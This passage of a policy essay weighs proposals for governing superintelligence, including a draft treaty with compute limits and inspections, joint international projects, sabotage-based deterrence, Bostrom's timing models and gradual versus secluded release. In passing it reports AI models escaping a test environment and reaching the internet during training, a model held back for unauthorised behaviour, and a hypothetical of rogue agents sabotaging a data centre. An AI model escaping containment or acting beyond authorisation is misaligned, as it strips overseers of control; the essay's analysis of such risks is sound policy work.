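A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the treaty in the MIRI draft. If the council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council could act only by consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting such an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by having each superpower also monitor the other with its own intelligence agencies.

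A country that broke the rules, or was about to, would normally face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first. If those failed or there was no time for them, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Any country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

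Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, so they sketch a gradual route. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They could then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs, and later test verification methods while negotiating the limits. The treaty would take effect only after that. The last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it.

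The ban is meant to end once certain conditions are met. These might include a record of several years in which alignment researchers solved the relevant problems, a consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions come close to the claim's, but they appear in the commentary and not in the treaty's articles. The treaty has no end date, and amending it would require the council's consensus, so either superpower could keep the ban in force after everyone else was satisfied that the conditions had been met.

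### Building it together

The usual model for a joint project is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in the 1950s, largely because none of them could afford the biggest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and do no military work.

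A superintelligence project could share funding in the same way, but it could not publish its work, because anyone who had the model's weights could run it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed, highly secure consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of their own.

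In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial precedent. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, and the American member, a company called Comsat, began with a 61% share. More than 80 countries had joined by 1973, and the American share fell as membership grew. A leading country might prefer this arrangement to CERN's because it could keep most of the control at first, while its partners gained access to something they couldn't build themselves.

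Control of a superintelligence would be much harder to share than control of a satellite. If France had seized CERN's buildings, it would have gained only research equipment, but a country that seized the data centre holding a superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage over its partners. The members would therefore have to trust the host or make the system impossible to run without several countries' approval. A 61% share of the votes would also be much less acceptable if the decisions concerned every country's future.

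The membership of a joint project also matters. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the international satellite communications organisation, and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no great harm, but a Western superintelligence project that excluded China could give China a strong reason to start its own.

How much safety a joint project adds also depends on whether its members close their national projects. If five separate groups each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41%, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Replacing all five with an equally fallible joint project would lower this to 10%, but adding the joint project as a sixth would raise it to 47%.

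Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The two never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a joint AI monopoly would face some of the same obstacles, but suggests that countries could cooperate on safety research even if everything else failed. Whoever finished first would then be more likely to know how to align the system.

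Scher and colleagues would leave a joint project until the end, because an international body knows no more than a company does about aligning a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to starting a joint project now, but it is less persuasive against one that would do only safety research until its members agreed to go further.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would regard a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project. If every state expected this,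 none would have much reason to make such a bid. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could begin with spies quietly corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. To keep this from turning into a wider war, the three recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

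Critics doubt that states would notice such a bid in time. Unlike a nuclear attack, the training run that produces a superintelligence may look like the one before it. At the speeds given in the MIRI paper, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A foreign intelligence agency would have to detect the run, work out its purpose and persuade a president to act before it finished. METR had reviewers inside Anthropic, who would usually know more than a spy, yet people still disagreed for months about whether the company had crossed its own early warning threshold.

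The threat also has to be credible. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. They think either might take that risk if the other's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The threat would therefore be most credible when it was most dangerous to carry out. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

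The effects of sabotage may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed thousands more. An AI developer with a backup of its model could resume training on other chips. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its chips and spread them out, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

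Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that countries would consider sabotage even if no one adopted it as a doctrine. The MIRI draft would authorise some of the same attacks, including pre-emptive ones, but only on credible evidence that someone is breaking a written limit or is about to. This gives both sides a clearer idea of what would provoke an attack. Deterrence without such limits might stop a bid for dominance, but it would not make the builders informed or thoughtful.

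### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could find the largest training sites fairly easily. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, power lines and heat. Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to do anything the treaty prohibits. The power figures below assume 700 watts per H100, and the other figures come from Scher and colleagues.

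| H100-equivalent chips | Power for the chips | Time to perform 10^24 operations | When authorities expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 |

Sixteen chips use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so inspectors would need sales records, informers and some luck to find a cluster of that size. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, which conflicts with its expectation that the smallest will take until the second year. Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

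A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a better training method without their electricity use revealing it. Interviews and audits might deter some of them, but inspectors have no way to detect work on algorithms comparable to using satellite photographs to find large facilities.

The use of existing models has also become harder to police since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues noted that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence simply by being run. By late 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision. A data centre could now do a great deal of prohibited research without training any models, so inspectors would have to know what the models running there were working on. Scher and colleagues warned that a delay would make monitoring harder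 for this reason.

### Whether the compute limits would hold

Better algorithms let developers build the same model with fewer operations. If a model takes C operations today and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, it will fit under a limit L after

ln(C/L) ÷ ln(g) years

Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so 10^26 is a reasonable upper figure for a strong recent model. The MIRI paper uses a threefold yearly gain, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates about sixfold.

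| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^26 model fits under the ban (10^24) | Years until it needs no permission (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |

A treaty meant to last for decades could therefore fail within about four years to stop people from training models as strong as today's best. A model that took fewer than 10^26 operations would fit under the limit sooner. The 16-chip limit has the same weakness. With a threefold yearly gain, inspectors would have to lower it to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three years to keep the same protection.

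These figures assume that research continues as before, which the treaty is supposed to prevent. If the research ban held efficiency gains to 20% a year, it would take 25 years before a model that now needs 10^26 operations could be trained within the treaty's limit. How long the treaty works therefore depends mainly on restricting research, which is the part inspectors are least able to check. A single discovery could also shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

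A compute limit that worked for only a few years could still be valuable if researchers used the time well. The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more people under inspection.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, to give others time to respond. By contrast, a government that expelled AI inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI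 chips, which might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

Even with these advantages, nuclear controls have failed several times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Most experts still consider the treaty a success because many more countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would have failed if four countries had built it anyway.

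### Cheating, surveillance and a ban that never ends

Governments have certainly cheated on arms treaties. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, whereas the MIRI draft has many overlapping ones, and a secret AI project would need a staff. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

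1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The draft would encourage informers by offering them and their families asylum. But if fear of punishment lowered each person's chance of informing to 0.1%, the chance that at least one person informs would fall to 18%.

This is one reason to worry that a treaty would favour authoritarian governments, which can frighten their employees more effectively and have no free press to expose them. Satellites and chip sales records work equally well in any country, so the advantage would be greatest for small projects, which those methods are more likely to miss. The American government would also give up a lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. They answer that a lead is worth little if it ends in a superintelligence nobody can control. Someone who thinks an American company could control it will not be convinced, and better verification would not settle that disagreement.

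The treaty could also make democracies less free. Officials would track where certain scientists worked and question them about their research, and a government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research, and that a superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. This reply is reasonable while the rules affect only data centres and several thousand specialists. It would be much weaker if better algorithms forced governments to monitor home computers, a step that Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable.

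Other critics fear that a temporary ban would become permanent, because officials are rarely blamed for delay. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the council's members would keep their vetoes. A fixed expiry date would prevent an endless ban, but every country would then know when to be ready to race. A better compromise might be to write the conditions for ending the ban into the treaty and require the council to explain publicly, at each review, which ones were still unmet. Both superpowers would keep their vetoes but would have to justify using them.

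### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November.

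Both sides put these commitments in writing, but in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American one announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses "AI" in both places. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The term covers AI in general, as it does in other American documents since Trump's order, so the two countries had not begun negotiating about superintelligence in particular. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

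Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". They agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term, so he may have meant AI in general. China's account included a call to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

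The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

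None of this limits what anyone may train. In the MIRI plan, the dialogue and the incident channel would belong to the early confidence-building stages, before verification begins. Such steps can lead to binding agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, although they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

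The two governments could make the new channel more useful by deciding what counts as an incident. OpenAI's incident of 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet, would be a good test case. If neither side would report something like that to the other, the channel is unlikely to give much warning of a superintelligence.

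## What waiting costs, and the case for gradual public release

An effective treaty would hold back the benefits of superintelligence as well as its dangers. Our World in Data estimates that 63 million people died in 2025, and a superintelligence that could cure most diseases might prevent a large share of such deaths. Someone can therefore accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still think a long wait would be worse. Others accept the danger but object to building it in seclusion, because a society that has never used anything similar will be badly prepared for it.

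### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has written about delay twice and reached different conclusions. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars and that advanced technology would let each star support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling them means the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

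Despite this loss, Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, which is longer than anyone is proposing to wait.

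The argument assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones, and it relies on forecasts about the very distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that hardly anyone would accept a catastrophic war now in exchange for enormous benefits calculated over the next billion years. People sensibly refuse such bargains because nobody can predict consequences that far ahead. This is a good reason to distrust most long-range calculations, but extinction is unusual because its main effect on later generations is easy to predict.

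Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to put more weight on speed, because those people might die of old age before the benefits arrived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that case. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that success would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that failure would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching now increases life expectancy when

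(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom isn't recommending a 97% risk, because people could also launch later, when it might be safer. His next model lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die at a constant rate, and finds the launch date that gives the longest life expectancy. These are some of the results:

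| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

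The longest waits occur when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so there is little reason to keep waiting. If it is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement, so a long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is very high.

The results also depend on how people value their future. Someone who discounts later years by 3% a year has less to gain from living for centuries, so with an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from 14 years to 76. A big improvement in the quality of life shortens the best wait. A sick 80-year-old also has much more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

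### The price of one year

The world's death rate gives a rough price for a single year of waiting. Last year's 63 million deaths were about 0.8% of the world's population. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching now and q the risk after another year of safety research. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p, and survives both the wait and a later launch with probability 0.992 × (1 − q). These are equal when

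p − q = 0.008 × (1 − p) ÷ 0.992

| Risk if launched now | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait | Fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 percentage points | 80% |
| 5% | 0.77 points | 15% |
| 20% | 0.65 points | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 0.8% |

If the risk is 20%, a year's research has to reduce it only to about 19.35% to justify the delay. Most people who think the risk is that high would probably expect a year of serious work to achieve more. If the risk is 1%, the research has to remove most of it. People who disagree about waiting may therefore really disagree about how large the risk is.

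Bostrom's model overstates the death rate during a short wait by a factor of about three. It spreads deaths evenly over a life expectancy of 40 years, which gives a rate of 2.5% a year. But most living people are young or middle-aged and will die much later, so 0.8% is closer to the truth for a wait of a few years. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of eight months at 2.5% and almost eleven years at 0.8%. The true figure would be somewhat lower than eleven years, because people's death rate rises as they age.

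Safety research probably won't keep reducing the risk by the same proportion each year, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, the first year of work removes 5 percentage points, and each later year removes half as much as the year before. The fourth year then removes about 0.6 points, but it would need to remove about 0.7 to justify the wait for someone who counts only living people. That person would therefore launch after three years.

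Someone who also counts future generations would wait longer. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a year's delay is as bad as an extra ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk, which makes the wait in this example 26 years. But a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against background dangers like these, and Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. With an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, the wait in this example falls to six years.

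| Who counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 3 years | 11.3% |
| Future generations too, with a background danger of 0.1% a year | 6 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations too, with no background danger | 26 years | 10.0% |

The waits are very different, but the risk at launch is nearly the same, because in this example waiting can't reduce it below 10%. Anyone who cared about future generations would take that as a reason to look for a different way to build a superintelligence, or not to build one.

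Binder also warns that selfish people who value their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole does. Giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, presumably because they would launch sooner.

### When to pause

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers can build the system but before they deploy it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to make rapid gains in the first weeks and months, then smaller ones. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

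He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. A pause could also drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, capabilities could jump when the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a related drawback in its model of a developer's choices. A pause stops the developer from taking new risks but leaves it exposed to risk from the models it already has. A month of delay is worthwhile only if what the developer learns protects its later work by more than it loses through that exposure.

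Bostrom would let the builders learn much of what they need from the finished system, whereas the claim requires them to be informed before they build it. His approach depends on a site that can hold a superintelligence while people study it, and his models assume the catastrophe happens at launch. But OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, before their release, so the danger can come before launch. If the first superintelligence could escape during the pause for study, it would be a mistake to hurry to that stage.

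Critics also object to what the model leaves out. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that many care what happens to the world after they die. LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that a superintelligence could produce results worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view and does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but putting living people first is much less extreme than not caring whether anyone comes after them.

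### Whether the benefits require superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes for himself and Nate Soares that people would die because of a delay, unless superintelligence would have killed those same people anyway. They would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Until then, they recommend ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI systems that speed it up, and preserving the brains of people who die so that later doctors might revive them.

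Their first point is decisive if disaster is nearly certain, but much weaker if the risk is 10%. The alternatives matter at any level of risk because they would mean fewer people die during the wait. If they halved the world's death rate, a year's wait at a 20% risk would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, instead of 0.65. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would make the optimal wait longer. He describes progress in longevity medicine as slow so far. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so it is still uncertain whether these methods work.

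Others expect most of the benefits to come from general-purpose AI that stops short of superintelligence. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) argued that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems no more capable than people can understand and control. There is now good evidence that such systems can make important discoveries. In 2026 an unreleased general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem from 1946. But Aguirre wanted to stop not far beyond the frontier models of early 2024, which could not have done this. The result supports his view that major discoveries don't require superintelligence, but it also shows that his proposed limit might have prevented discoveries like this one.

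*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions whether superintelligence would bring the promised benefits. It treats intelligence as many separate abilities, each useful only in some settings, so it is unclear how "more" intelligence would help with a given problem. A system that excelled at everything might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change came too late. A more limited system might be useful, but its supporters rarely explain how its abilities would end poverty or global warming.

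The paper also relies on the weaknesses of earlier AI systems, and progress since then has undermined that argument. Its question about particular benefits is still good. People die of Alzheimer's disease largely because nobody knows how to cure it, and a much better scientist could plausibly change that. Climate change is different, because people already know many ways to cut emissions but disagree about who should pay. A superintelligence could settle that disagreement by being extraordinarily persuasive or by taking charge, and many people would consider either a harm.

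### Gradual release or seclusion

OpenAI has long argued that society should get used to AI in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one because people can experience the advantages and drawbacks, governments can write rules, and developers can correct mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. The company calls this iterative deployment, and under it the public's use of each model helps prepare society for the next.

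In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted iterative deployment with the company's caution over GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld in 2019. OpenAI now associated such caution with the belief that AGI would arrive in a single leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. The company had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, much as iterative deployment recommends. Brundage worried that the new account would push OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

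Safe Superintelligence Inc. began with the opposite plan. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They intended to make a safe superintelligence their first product, and said that selling nothing before then would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. A company that sells nothing can delay a model without losing customers. But it can't learn about problems from ordinary use, and the public would first encounter its work when that work is most dangerous. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it.

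The events of 2026 support using models in stages more clearly than they support releasing them to everyone. When OpenAI gave a small group of employees a long-running model, it found failures that its tests had missed, and it could withdraw the model easily. Millions of users would have found more failures, but those failures would also have been harder to contain.

Public release has become riskier as models have become better at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Gradual release gives society time to adapt to such a model, during which criminals can also learn to use it.

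Developers and governments have responded by restricting who gets access first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer. In September, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent at completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

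Patel now wants to make public release compulsory. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he supports Amodei's waiting period but would add a rule that a model may help build its successor only after the public has used it for at least 90 days. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a release slows research and because money from current products matters less to a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence. His rule would let outsiders find problems in a model before it helped build the next one, and would show voters how far AI had advanced.

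Patel also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use for building other models. If monitors can't stop a user from making a weapon with its help, they probably can't catch a group of rogue agents sabotaging a data centre. The argument is persuasive about monitoring, but a company can at least choose which employees use an internal model. Requiring public release before a model is used to build others would also give a company in a hurry a new reason to release a model it had doubts about.

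Even the strongest supporters of gradual release need to set a limit on what can be released. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it. Developers can learn some of how to do this by releasing weaker models, but they would have to learn the rest before releasing a superintelligence.

### Open development

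Some people would go further and publish the models themselves. In October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation organised a joint statement that described openness as an antidote to the dangers of AI. Its signatories argued that openness would let independent researchers find flaws a company had missed, help small developers compete, and reduce a few firms' control over the technology. They also disputed that secrecy makes software safe, since public scrutiny has helped secure much of the code that runs the internet.

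People often respond to fears about misuse by asking how much an open model adds to what people can already do. If a web search gives an attacker the same help, banning the model achieves little. This test is sensible for ordinary models, but the result would be very different for a superintelligence, which by definition would let people do things they couldn't do before.

Flaws can also be harder to fix in an open model than in open software. A programmer who finds a bug can usually publish a small repair for everyone to install. Researchers who discover that a model deceives its users may not know how to fix it, and people who prefer the dangerous version can keep running it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was one of the most prominent supporters of open models in 2024, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to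 be careful about what it published.

Openness may do the most good after a delay. The lag between the best closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. That works for security flaws in a browser, which a company can fix in days. The lag would be too short for hospitals with old equipment, and nobody knows what the equivalent fix would be for superintelligence.

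### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind the claim. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products, persuading people to use them and reorganising businesses around them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines as well as replace steam engines with motors.

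They also think control matters more than intelligence, because a system becomes dangerous when people give it power. Companies can limit that power with familiar methods, such as restricting what software may access, monitoring it and checking its work. They doubt AI will do much better than well-trained people with simple tools at some tasks, such as predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

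Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to restriction. They would improve computer security, strengthen defences against disease and collect better information about accidents, so that society could withstand misuse no matter who had the technology. They think limits on who may build advanced AI are fragile, because training gets cheaper and a single leak can defeat them. Such limits would also concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on the same few systems.

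Later evidence so far supports their view of the wider economy. Patel, who expects very rapid progress, wrote in December 2026 that, as far as the data showed, AI had not yet automated any white-collar jobs from start to finish. But AI companies adopt their own models much faster than hospitals or banks do, and Anthropic used Claude for research without having to wait for customers to change their habits. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

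The claim that familiar controls are enough has faced a harder test. The July and September incidents happened at OpenAI, which employs many specialists, and that is worrying for companies with less expertise. But both ended without a catastrophe, as supporters of resilience would hope. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture shows that people can be much further from the limits of what is possible than they seem. It provides little evidence about elections or persuasion, where supporters of resilience made more specific predictions.

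Astra is the most direct test of the preference for resilience. The same ability can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it, and the company benefits most if it gets the model first. That means keeping the model from everyone else while the repairs are made, so even a policy of resilience needs some restriction.
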